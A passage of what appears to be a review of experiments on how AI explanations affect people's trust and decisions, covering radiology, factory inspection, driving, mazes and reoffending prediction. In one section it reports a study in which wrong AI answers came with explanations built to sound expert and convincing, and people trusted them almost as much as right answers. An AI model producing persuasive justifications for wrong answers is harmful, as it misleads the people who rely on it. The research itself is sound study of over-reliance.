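Ahn and colleagues wrote only one scenario each for lending and driving. The two medical scenarios differed in their outcomes, as did the two about films. Their results therefore cannot separate the effect of a setting from the effect of the particular explanations written for it. The order might have been different if the driving app had predicted a late arrival because of roadworks, or on a route the driver had never taken.

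People can prefer different explanations for different actions by the same system. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied systems that choose their actions based on beliefs, goals and preferences. In an online survey, 104 people read about three actions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. For each action, they chose between a full explanation and a contrastive one.

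| Action | Contrastive explanation, in short | Significant preference |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | They were all at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Drone heads for a charging station | It was not at the station yet | Full |
| Drone hands over supplies | It had reached the responder with them, and they were still undelivered | None |
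| Drone heads for the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | None |

People preferred the contrastive explanation for the robot's first two actions and the full explanation for its third, though the robot, its user and its task were the same. For the third action, the contrastive explanation didn't mention that the first side of the pancake was ready. It explained why the robot had used a spatula rather than tossing the pancake, but Winikoff suggests that people may not have been thinking of tossing. Miller describes this difficulty, that people usually don't say which alternative they have in mind.

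The drone's trip to the charging station fits the same pattern, because the contrastive explanation never mentioned the low battery. In both cases, people preferred the full explanation when the short one left out the most obvious reason. The brief example in Ahn's loan scenario also left out the most obvious reason, and it came last. Some apparent differences between styles may therefore come from whether the explanation included the reason people were looking for.

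Ahn's experiment shows that contrastive explanations are not everyone's first choice, and it gives good reason to doubt that any one style suits every decision. The team assigned scenarios at random, so differences between the groups of people are unlikely to explain the changes in ranking. But the evidence is too limited to support a rule such as "use comparisons over time in driving apps".

### Is the preferred explanation better than none?

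The results apply only loosely to robots, self-driving cars and doctors. Ahn's scenarios included no robots, and the driving app only predicted an arrival time. In the medical scenarios, participants imagined being patients, so their rankings are more relevant to symptom checkers than to clinical decision support. Participants also answered before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and people who have since become used to long written answers from AI systems might rank the styles differently.

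The ranking method is another limitation. People had to put one of the six explanations first even if they would have preferred none. Ranks are also relative, so the complete explanation could have ranked lower in the loan scenario only because people liked the counterfactual more. Ahn and colleagues suggest that future studies compare explanations with no explanation.

Besides asking all participants which style they preferred, Winikoff randomly divided them into three groups of about 35, who read full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full ones did. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people who read no explanation did.

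For two actions, flipping the pancake and heading for the charging station, people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. These were the same two actions for which participants had preferred the full explanation. Winikoff speculates that explanations that are too long or complex can reduce confidence. Both actions seem sensible, so people probably had no good reason to be less confident. As with Koo's drivers, a designer who relied on preferences alone would have chosen poorly.

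## Does the same explanation change decisions differently from one task to another?

People can prefer one explanation but make better decisions with another, so a fairer way to test the effect of the setting is to give people the same style of explanation on different tasks and record their decisions. No published experiment appears to have done this across robots, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. The closest experiments compare predicting crime with predicting tree species, and inspecting circuit boards with reading chest X-rays.

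### Reoffending and tree species

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested four explanation styles on two prediction tasks. They asked 782 people whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 people whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

Each person worked through 32 cases. In each one, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The model was confident about some cases and unsure about others. A control group saw only the model's prediction. The other groups also saw feature importance, feature contributions, a counterfactual or the most similar past cases.

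Wang and Yin judged each style of explanation by whether it helped people understand the model, notice when its predictions were uncertain, and match their trust to how often it was right. The last criterion is close to appropriate reliance.

On the familiar reoffending task, feature contributions met more of the criteria than the other styles. On the forest task, many of the styles met none. Counterfactuals resemble how people explain things to each other, but they did not seem to make people's trust match the model's accuracy, even on the familiar task. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), an extended version of the study, reports three experiments with a simpler and a more complex type of model. Feature contributions kept their advantage on the familiar task even when the model was complex.

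Familiarity could plausibly explain the difference, since most people have some idea whether earlier arrests should count against a defendant, but few know which soils suit spruce. But the two tasks differ in other ways too. A prediction about a defendant has moral weight, and people may hold firm but mistaken views about crime. The extended version describes participants as believing they had more expertise, which does not mean they predicted better.

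The forest experiment was also smaller. If the researchers divided people evenly, each group had about 156 people on the reoffending task and 112 on the forest task. An effect would have to be about 18% larger on the forest task to reach statistical significance, so an explanation style could meet a criterion on one task and miss it on the other even if it helped equally on both.

Meeting these criteria does not guarantee better decisions either. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) lists Wang and Yin's experiment among several in which feature-based explanations failed to improve people's decisions. In its own experiment, in which people thought aloud as they worked, feature-based explanations led people to follow wrong predictions and left them no more accurate than they were without AI. Example-based explanations reduced over-reliance,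 and people who saw them did better than either the AI alone or unaided people.

Some effects of explanations seem to recur across tasks. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and the AI could do better together than either did alone. Explanations did not increase that gain, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

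Bansal and colleagues chose an AI of that accuracy because earlier studies had found that explanations improved results only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two working together. When the AI is more accurate, people can improve their results simply by agreeing with it more often.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps on professionals in two jobs. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers looked for defects in 200 images of circuit boards. In an online experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

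The researchers kept the two experiments as similar as they could. In both, 14% of the images contained a defect or lesion. The AI gave each image a score from 0 to 100, and participants knew that a score below 90 suggested a problem and that the AI could make mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap. Both groups had the same advice, so the comparison isolates the effect of the heatmap.

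The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defects or lesions that people found and the share of sound boards or healthy X-rays that they passed. Someone who passed every image would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. In the table, the rate for sound boards and healthy X-rays can be calculated from the two figures above it.

| | Inspectors, score only | Inspectors, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
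|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 26 | 61 | 52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Sound boards or healthy X-rays passed | 95.2% | 99.6% | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

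Heatmaps significantly raised balanced accuracy, by 7.7 points for factory inspectors and 4.7 for radiologists, without slowing people down. The 3-point difference between these gains is about as large as its standard error (*p* is roughly 0.3), so balanced accuracy alone gives no clear evidence that the setting mattered.

Inspectors with heatmaps found more defects and rejected fewer sound boards. Radiologists, however, found the same share of lesions with or without heatmaps, and improved only by raising fewer false alarms on healthy X-rays. Senoner and colleagues suggest that radiologists were cautious because overlooking a lesion is worse than sending a healthy patient for another scan. That would explain why the radiologists found 90% of the lesions while the AI alone found 71%, and why they raised so many false alarms.

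Which job seems to benefit more depends on the measure. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all images judged correctly, rose from about 93.3% to 98.6% for inspectors and from about 70.9% to 79.0% for radiologists. Radiologists gained more by this measure because the heatmaps helped them with healthy X-rays, which made up most of the images. A hospital that cared mainly about missed lesions would see no benefit.

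### Catching the AI's mistakes

Inspectors overruled significantly more of the AI's errors when they had heatmaps (*p* = 0.007). Radiologists overruled fewer, 50.8% compared with 57.7% without heatmaps, but Senoner and colleagues report no test of this difference. Their discussion says that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, although this was true only of the inspectors.

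The paper gives enough information for a rough test. The AI was wrong about five X-rays, so the 61 radiologists without heatmaps made 305 decisions about wrong advice and overruled it 176 times. The 52 with heatmaps made 260 such decisions and overruled it 132 times. Treating each decision as independent gives a *p* value of about 0.10, so the fall in overruling could be due to chance.

The evidence is stronger that the two changes differ from each other, which is what matters for comparing settings. The share of errors caught rose by 10.5 percentage points among inspectors and fell by 6.9 among radiologists. That 17.4-point difference is about three times its standard error (*p* is roughly 0.003). Heatmaps probably helped inspectors catch errors more than they helped radiologists, even if they had no real effect on how many errors radiologists caught.

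This calculation allows for chance differences between people but not between images. The AI made only five errors on the circuit boards too, and everyone doing the same job saw the same five. One unusually obvious defect or misleading X-ray could have changed the result considerably.

The heatmaps made inspectors better at telling the AI's good advice from bad, but mainly made radiologists more willing to agree with the AI. Without heatmaps, inspectors followed right advice 79.9 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With heatmaps, the gap was 95.5 points. Among radiologists, the gap hardly changed, from 30.1 points to 32.9.

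The types of error do not explain this difference, because in both jobs the AI overlooked two problems and raised three false alarms. Radiologists found 90.4% of the seven lesions, so on average they must have caught at least two thirds of those the AI had missed. False alarms therefore made up at least two thirds of the AI errors they accepted. A bright patch on a healthy lung may make a false alarm more convincing, but the published averages cannot show whether that happened.

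### How accurate does the AI have to be?

The formula for accuracy shows how much the missed errors matter. With heatmaps, radiologists followed right advice 9.7 points more often and caught wrong advice 6.9 points less often. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the heatmap therefore raises accuracy when:

**9.7*p* > 6.9(1 − *p*)**

This is true when *p* is above 6.9 ÷ 16.6, or about 42%. The AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, or 90%, which is far above that threshold. No such threshold applies to the inspectors, because they followed correct advice more often and also caught more errors.

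The table shows how many points heatmaps would add to ordinary accuracy at different levels of AI accuracy, if people kept following and overruling the AI at the same rates.

| AI is right | Inspectors | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | +5.6 | +8.0 |
| 70% of the time | +6.7 | +4.7 |
| 50% of the time | +7.8 | +1.4 |
| 30% of the time | +8.9 | −1.9 |

As the AI gets less accurate, heatmaps help factory inspectors more and radiologists less. A hospital that switched to a less accurate model, or used the same model on patients unlike those in its training data, could lose most of the benefit of heatmaps. These figures are only a rough guide, because people would probably behave differently with a less accurate AI.

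The 42% is uncertain because it depends on a fall that might be due to chance. On the rough test above, the true change in the share of errors that radiologists caught could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 1. If the fall was 15 points, the AI would have to be right about 61% of the time for heatmaps to help, which is still well below the 90% it achieved.

The formula treats all errors alike, but that matters less here, because heatmaps did not change how many lesions radiologists found.

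The radiologists' result also fits the pattern Bansal and colleagues described. The AI alone judged 90% of the X-rays correctly, while radiologists with heatmaps judged 79% correctly, so agreeing with the AI more often was bound to help on average. Inspectors with heatmaps judged 98.6% of the boards correctly, compared with 97.5% for the AI alone, and 73% of them had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI, which they could not have achieved by deferring to it.

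### What else differed between the two jobs

To test whether inspectors caught more errors because they knew their products so well, Senoner and colleagues gave the circuit boards to members of the public recruited online. Among the 288 people who had the AI's help, those with heatmaps overruled 79.1% of its errors, compared with 65.8% for those with only the score. The heatmap group also followed correct advice slightly more often (95.2% versus 92.9%).

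Lay people were much worse than inspectors at catching errors, but heatmaps helped both groups equally, widening the gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice by 15.6 points. Professional knowledge therefore cannot be the whole reason heatmaps worked better in the factory than on X-rays. But these lay people were probably more careful than most, because the team removed recruits who gave up, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or performed very badly. That left 430 of the original 861, including a group that worked without AI.

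The researchers chose circuit boards for this test because lay people could do the task. Workers and lay people alike had a picture of a faultless board to compare with the image. When a heatmap marked part of a board, they could check the same spot in the picture to see whether something was wrong. No single picture could serve this purpose for an X-ray, because healthy lungs vary, while faultless boards of the same type look identical.

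The two kinds of heatmap also came from different methods. The factory system scored each board on its overall similarity to images of faultless boards. Its heatmap marked where they differed, so it showed almost directly what the score was based on. The X-ray system used a neural network trained on 224,316 images, and a separate technique estimated which regions had influenced its answer.

Estimates of this kind vary with the technique. The researchers made X-ray heatmaps with two other techniques and compared them with the ones radiologists saw. The average correlation was 0.92 for one technique and 0.63 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match. Both jobs used the same style of explanation, but the factory heatmap probably showed more directly what the system had detected.

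The AI was also more accurate on circuit boards than on X-rays, and the inspectors worked in their own factory while the radiologists took part online. Because the experiment used only one task from each field, it cannot show which of these differences mattered. The results do show that a heatmap can improve decisions in two quite different jobs, though it may work differently in each.

Results also vary within medicine. In the experiment on brain scans described earlier, adding a heatmap to an AI's prediction raised neurosurgeons' accuracy by less than one point. Senoner and colleagues report that in the experiment by Jabbour's team on acute respiratory failure, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with explained advice than with unexplained advice. They suggest that the gain was small because participants also saw advice from a deliberately biased model, which could have lowered their trust.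 The studies used different measures, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they vary about as much as the results for Senoner's two jobs. The effect of explanations may therefore vary at least as much between two hospital tasks as between a factory and a hospital.

### Misleading explanations in different subjects

Language models can write persuasive arguments for wrong answers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied how far such arguments keep people's trust. More than 200 people received answers from an AI. Right answers came with ordinary explanations, while wrong ones came with explanations designed to make them convincing.

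People reported almost the same trust in both. Most said they judged an answer by its explanation rather than by the facts or their view of the AI. Misleading explanations were most effective in subjects that depend on facts, such as medicine and business, and less so in subjects that depend on reasoning, such as mathematics and law. They also worked better on medium and hard questions than on easy ones.

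The results may have differed between the legal and medical questions because readers can spot a false step in an argument but can't check a medical statistic without looking it up. The medical questions may also have been harder for lay people.

The most convincing explanations resembled what an expert in the subject would say, with a neutral tone and suitable evidence. Explanations in an unsuitable style were much less convincing. This complicates the idea that explanations should match their subject, because a matching explanation can also make a wrong answer more believable.

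The result is about trust, and Fan and colleagues did not test professionals at work. A doctor reading a misleading explanation of a diagnosis has knowledge that most of these participants lacked. But expertise does not remove the risk of being misled. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists still followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning.

### An expert's mistakes in advising and in medicine

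Some reactions may be much the same in different settings. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied what people think of a human expert whose work an AI system checks. They ran nearly the same experiment in two fields, which few researchers have done, but they did not test explanations.

In the medical version, 166 people imagined being patients having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in a deep vein. They watched a technician who worked without AI, worked under automatic AI monitoring, or asked the AI for help. The technician either made a mistake and corrected it or made none, so the final scan was always satisfactory. The researchers combined the results with those of 157 people from an earlier study, in which the expert was an academic adviser.

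A mistake lowered all eight ratings that the two studies shared, including the expert's perceived competence and integrity and people's willingness to use the expert again. These effects did not differ systematically in size between advising and medicine. This is perhaps surprising, since a bad scan could have much worse consequences than bad course advice.

How the AI became involved mattered more in medicine than in advising. In medicine, people thought the technician was more expert when the AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician asked for its help or worked without it. The pattern in advising was significantly different. Patients may see automatic checks as a normal precaution and a request for help as a sign that the technician is unsure, but the experiment did not test this.

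Kim and colleagues cite work by Ploug and colleagues that found larger differences between fields. The factors that mattered most for trust in AI varied between healthcare, finance and law. Ploug and colleagues studied what makes people trust AI in general, whereas Kim's experiment measured how people reacted to one event. People may expect different things of AI in a hospital and a bank and still respond similarly when they see someone make a mistake.

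Two limitations weaken Kim's finding that mistakes had similar effects. Two fields, three ways of using AI and two levels of performance make twelve groups, which averaged only 27 people each, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference. The two fields were also tested in separate studies. Participants used an interactive system in the advising study but watched a video in the medical one, which could have hidden a real difference between the fields or produced a false one.

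## Which features of a setting could account for the differences?

Factories, hospitals and roads differ in so many ways that comparing results across them cannot show which difference mattered. Some researchers have therefore varied one possible moderator (a factor that changes the size or direction of an effect) at a time. Most of their experiments used puzzles or short texts, so they can show that a moderator matters but not how much of the difference between two real settings it explains.

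### Can the user check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user check the AI's answer, a property the paper calls verifiability. Its main example is a maze, where the AI reports that a route to the exit exists. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws its route, the user can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which is faster than finding a route. If the route does cross a wall, the user still doesn't know whether a valid one exists.

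The same style of explanation can let people verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm, it can highlight the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, and reading that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. If it wrongly classes a film review as positive, it can highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but reading that praise doesn't show that the reviewer disliked the film overall.

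Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tests from earlier studies to see whether people given AI advice with explanations did better than both the AI alone and people alone. They did in all five tests with verifiable explanations. They did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the last three tests, people also did better when shown only the AI's answer and a confidence score. The match between verifiable explanations and a benefit from explanations is perfect, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Four of the five successful tests also involved factual or multiple-choice questions, and the fifth used a maze.

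Medical tasks rarely allow such a quick check. An explanation can still expose an error, for example if a lung cancer detector marks something outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect this to help only occasionally, because an AI can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one. In the latter case, the user has to solve the problem from scratch to find out that the answer is right.

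Forecasts are even harder to check because nobody can know today whether a defendant will reoffend. They also make appropriate reliance hard to define. Suppose an AI recommends lending to two identical applicants, and one repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, a lender who took the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and over-relied once. Fok and Weld would instead judge this reliance by whether the lender had reason to expect the AI to decide better than the lender would alone.

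The scouting robots described earlier are a possible counterexample. A player who is told that the robot is 78% confident cannot use that figure to check whether the building is safe, yet such figures helped players make more correct decisions. Fok and Weld treat confidence scores as a baseline that explanations should beat, so they might not count this as an explanation. Either way, a good warning that the AI may be wrong can help people who cannot check its answer.

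Being able to check also doesn't guarantee a good result. The dermatology physicians Chanda's team studied could read the AI's sources, but they still often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

### Is checking worth the effort?

People who can check an answer may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They make the argument in words, but a simple formula captures it. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, a user who checks gets the right answer with probability *q*, a right answer is worth *R*, and checking takes effort worth *c*. Checking pays when:

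**(*q* − *p*)*R* > *c***

If a right answer earns 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time and checking always finds the right answer, then checking is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average. The costs of effort below are invented, and include the effort of solving the maze if the AI's route is wrong.

| Maze | Explanation | Effort of checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 2 cents | Check |
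| Small | Route drawn on the maze | 1 cent | Check |
| Large | None | 15 cents | Rely on the AI |
| Large | Route drawn on the maze | 6 cents | Check |
| Large | Route written as directions | 14 cents | Rely on the AI |

An explanation changes whether the user checks only if it lowers the effort of checking from above 10 cents to below 10 cents. It makes no difference in the small maze, where people would check anyway. In the large maze, the drawn route makes checking worthwhile, but the written directions are too tedious to follow.

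Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Drawing the AI's route made no difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. It did not reduce over-reliance at 25 by 25, although the team had expected it to. Written directions led to more over-reliance than a drawn route, and were no better than no explanation. In one version, which only 15 people saw, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody followed a wrong answer.

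Higher rewards also reduced over-reliance in an experiment with 114 people, who earned 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Another 76 people could choose to earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for one with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

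These explanations were unusually good because the AI's route visibly went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. A heatmap on an X-ray can look as convincing for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one. The experiments also kept the AI's accuracy fixed. According to the formula, checking would be worth only half a cent if the AI were right 99% of the time, so people may check less as AI systems improve, even though each missed error would still do as much harm.

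Higher stakes do not always improve how people use AI advice. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. In one part of the experiment, they earned 50 cents for a right answer. In another, they also lost 80 cents for a wrong one. The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but overall they did not rely on the AI more appropriately. People who saw either no explanation or a written one became somewhat more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

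People can tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones only about 55% of the time, and the AI in the experiment was right half the time. Extra effort could therefore hardly improve on the AI's answer (*q* was barely above *p*), so by the formula a larger reward could make little difference. High stakes should make doctors or drivers more careful, but they will catch more errors only if being careful makes their judgments more accurate.

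### What the user already knows

Wang and Yin's comparison of reoffending with forests could not separate the effect of people's knowledge from the effects of other differences between the tasks. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, addressed this by teaching people some of the tasks. They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. They taught only the students to tell male monarch butterflies from females, and taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. They taught neither group the third task, telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, so only the doctors were experts in it.

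Participants saw four images per task, each with an explanation of a different model's prediction. A heatmap marked either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image, and a score showed how faithfully the heatmap reflected the model. They then rated each model from −2 (reject it) to 2 (recommend it). The table shows how much a relevant region or a high faithfulness score raised the average rating.

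| | Doctors, butterfly sexes (untaught) | Students, butterfly sexes (taught) | Students, X-rays | Doctors, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap marked a relevant region | +0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| Heatmap had a high faithfulness score | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

People who knew the task gave much better ratings when the heatmap marked the right place, while people who didn't know it hardly reacted. Han and colleagues did not choose at random whom to teach, so other differences between students and doctors could have affected the butterfly result. But knowledge explains the ratings much better than profession does. The doctors ignored the heatmap's relevance when they were novices and responded strongly to it when they were experts, and both groups responded to it after learning to tell the two species apart.

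Han and colleagues also conclude that novices base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence is weaker here, since only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and on X-rays the faithfulness score affected the doctors' ratings more than the students'. The experiment measured willingness to recommend a model, not decisions about patients. Still, it suggests a risk that experts will approve of a heatmap because it marks the right anatomy, even if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

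Knowledge can also make an explanation unnecessary. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. They assigned 25 people to each of five kinds of presentation, and each person saw only one kind. The table shows how often people correctly judged whether the AI was right, by how well they said they knew the problem.

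| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary of reasoning | Argument for the answer | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80% | 64% | 79% | 77% | 62% |
| Might solve it, given time | 47% | 62% | 52% | 61% | 64% |
| Could not solve it | 47% | 59% | 57% | 51% | 57% |

Every kind of explanation improved on the bare answer for people who didn't know the solution, but none did for people who knew it. Palod and colleagues also measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Among people who didn't know the solution, false trust was 54% with the answer alone and between 44% and 54% with an explanation. Among those who knew it, false trust was 29% with the answer alone and between 21% and 33% with an explanation.

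Explanations may therefore be most useful to people who know enough to follow them but still need help. The largest gain in the table, 17 points, was for people who thought they might solve the problem. But the groups were small, people rated their own knowledge, and those who claimed to know the answer had to write it down before seeing the AI's. That extra step, rather than their knowledge, might have made them less responsive to explanations.

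Across all levels of knowledge, people shown both sides accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, compared with 60% and 54% for people shown only the answer. If this result holds up, it counts against a strict version of Fok and Weld's theory, because the researchers chose problems that participants would struggle to verify. But with about 100 wrong answers per group, the 7-point difference in how often people accepted them could easily be due to chance.

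Expertise in AI, as distinct from knowledge of the task, may not protect people from trusting explanations too much. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed people three robots that took the same actions but explained them differently. One robot gave only the numbers that determined its actions. People with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, and those with the background were more inclined to over-trust them. The study measured people's impressions of the robots, not decisions.

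### Laborious and ambiguous tasks

A task can be difficult because it takes work, like a large maze with one clear answer, or because it is ambiguous, like a blurred scan for which two diagnoses seem plausible however long the radiologist looks. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied ambiguity in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. In the main part of the experiment, all of them saw an AI's suggestion, and about half also saw which words had most influenced it.

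The researchers measured ambiguity by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. With five possible professions, at least a fifth of people must choose the most popular answer, so the scale was:

**difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8**

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are evenly spread. A biography counts as easy if everyone agrees on it, even if they are all wrong.

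Highlighted words made people less likely to follow wrong advice about easy biographies. The benefit shrank as the biographies became more ambiguous, and on the hardest ones, people who saw highlights agreed with the wrong advice slightly more than people who didn't. This is the reverse of the maze result, where explanations helped only with the hardest version.

How easily people can check an AI's answer can account for the results with both mazes and biographies. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check however large the maze is, and it saves more effort in a larger one. Highlighting "taught" and "clinic" in a biography helps a reader who is already fairly sure of the person's profession see where the AI went wrong, but it doesn't show whether someone who taught and worked in a clinic is a professor or a physician. Explanations should therefore help most with tasks that take a lot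 of work but whose answers are easy to check.

The evidence on ambiguity is weaker than the evidence from the maze experiments. The main test used only 14 biographies, many with similar difficulty scores. The change in the effect on agreement was significant (*p* = 0.039), but the corresponding change in accuracy was not (*p* = 0.118). The analysis also accounted for differences between people but not between biographies, which probably makes the agreement result look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues warn against generalising from one task and one explanation style.

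### Time pressure and attention

People in a hurry have less chance to check an AI's advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens using on-screen rules. Participants who had AI help always received an easily checked explanation with the advice. Half the participants saw countdown timers. A second-best medicine earned half marks for accuracy, but accepting one from the AI still counted as over-reliance.

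| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy with explained advice from the start | 77% | 74% |
| Over-reliance with explained advice from the start | 41% | 59% |
| Over-reliance with explained advice after a first answer | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure significantly increased over-reliance when people saw the AI's advice from the start. But it reduced accuracy far more among people without AI, so the advice improved accuracy more for people in a hurry (23 points) than for people with plenty of time (11 points). Following the AI more often can be sensible when people would otherwise make a rushed guess.

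An earlier experiment by the same team, in which 159 people worked with and without timers in turn, found no significant increase in over-reliance with the timers. People who had worked under time pressure kept working fast after the timers disappeared, which could have hidden the effect. Doctors might likewise keep working fast after a busy hour ends.

Nobody in these experiments saw advice without an explanation, so the experiments do not show whether time pressure makes explanations less useful. Haduong and Smith tested this in another part of their experiment, where people earned the 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Without the limit, a short explanation written by ChatGPT had helped people both to take good advice and to reject bad advice. With the limit, both benefits disappeared, although people used only about 20 seconds on average. One participant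 admitted to simply accepting the AI's answers when the timer was running.

It is not clear why the text had helped. ChatGPT wrote it to justify an answer it was given and could have argued for the opposite one, so readers had little to check. Even with the time limit, people who saw the text were more accurate overall than those who saw no explanation.

There is less evidence from medicine. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI advice in pathology, reliance averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully). The difference is small and concerns advice rather than explanations.

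Time pressure can make people rely less on AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise their first answer, perhaps because people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they already have. Some explanations can still help in urgent situations. When drivers in a simulator had to take control quickly, spoken explanations generally led to the best takeovers.

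Even people with plenty of time may not read an explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants spent much less time on the AI's suggestion and explanation when it confirmed their first choice. This fits the idea that people look for reasons when something surprises them. It also means that an explanation is least likely to help users correct an error they share with the AI. In a clinic, even disagreement may not be enough to draw attention. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, physicians looked at explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

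An explanation's format affects how much time it takes. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations on very small devices. All of them made people slower to choose a recommendation, but structured explanations that were always on display added less than half as much time as unstructured ones. A driver might have time for a few words or a symbol but not a sentence.

### Can the user still act?

An explanation can improve a decision only if the user still has one to make. In the cost-benefit formula, a passenger who cannot influence the car gains nothing from checking it, so *R* is zero and checking is not worth even a small effort. On this account, explanations should affect what drivers do, but for passengers they should mainly affect how they feel.

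The comparison between Koo's drivers and Jin's passengers fits this prediction, but the experiments differed in too many ways to test it. The experiment by Du and colleagues came closer to a test, because on one ride the car asked for permission to act, which gave the passenger a decision to make. Asking for permission did not increase trust ratings, but those ratings do not show whether people used the explanation well. A better test would put people in the same simulated car with the same explanations and give only half of them a working brake.

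People's ability to act on an explanation cannot fully explain the differences, because people also respond to explanations they can do nothing about. The viewers in the experiment by Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues could not control the car on their screens, but they still lost confidence in its driving when it gave a wrong reason. They may have been thinking about whether to ride in such a car in future, which passengers can decide even if they can't change the current journey.

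### Five users compared

The table below describes five kinds of user by these features. E marks an entry based on an experiment in that setting or a simulation of it, and I marks an inference. Even an E entry doesn't show that the feature accounts for how well explanations work for that user.

Only six of the 30 entries are based on evidence. Kaufman's and Omeiza's experiments showed that people can notice when a car's explanation does not match the road, and Koo's drivers could steer in response to what they heard. The entries for radiologists draw on Senoner's X-ray experiment and on Han's experiment with doctors, some of whom came from a hospital's radiology department.

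| | Household robot's owner | Driver sharing control | Robotaxi passenger | Radiologist | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can they check the explanation?** | Often, by looking around the room (I) | Yes, against the road, if there is time (I) | Yes, against the road (E) | Partly, against the scan (E) | Seldom (I) |
| **Effort and reward of checking** | Little effort, usually low stakes (I) | Distracts from driving, high stakes (I) | Little effort, but little to gain during the ride (I) | Considerable effort, high stakes (I) | Great effort, high stakes (I) |
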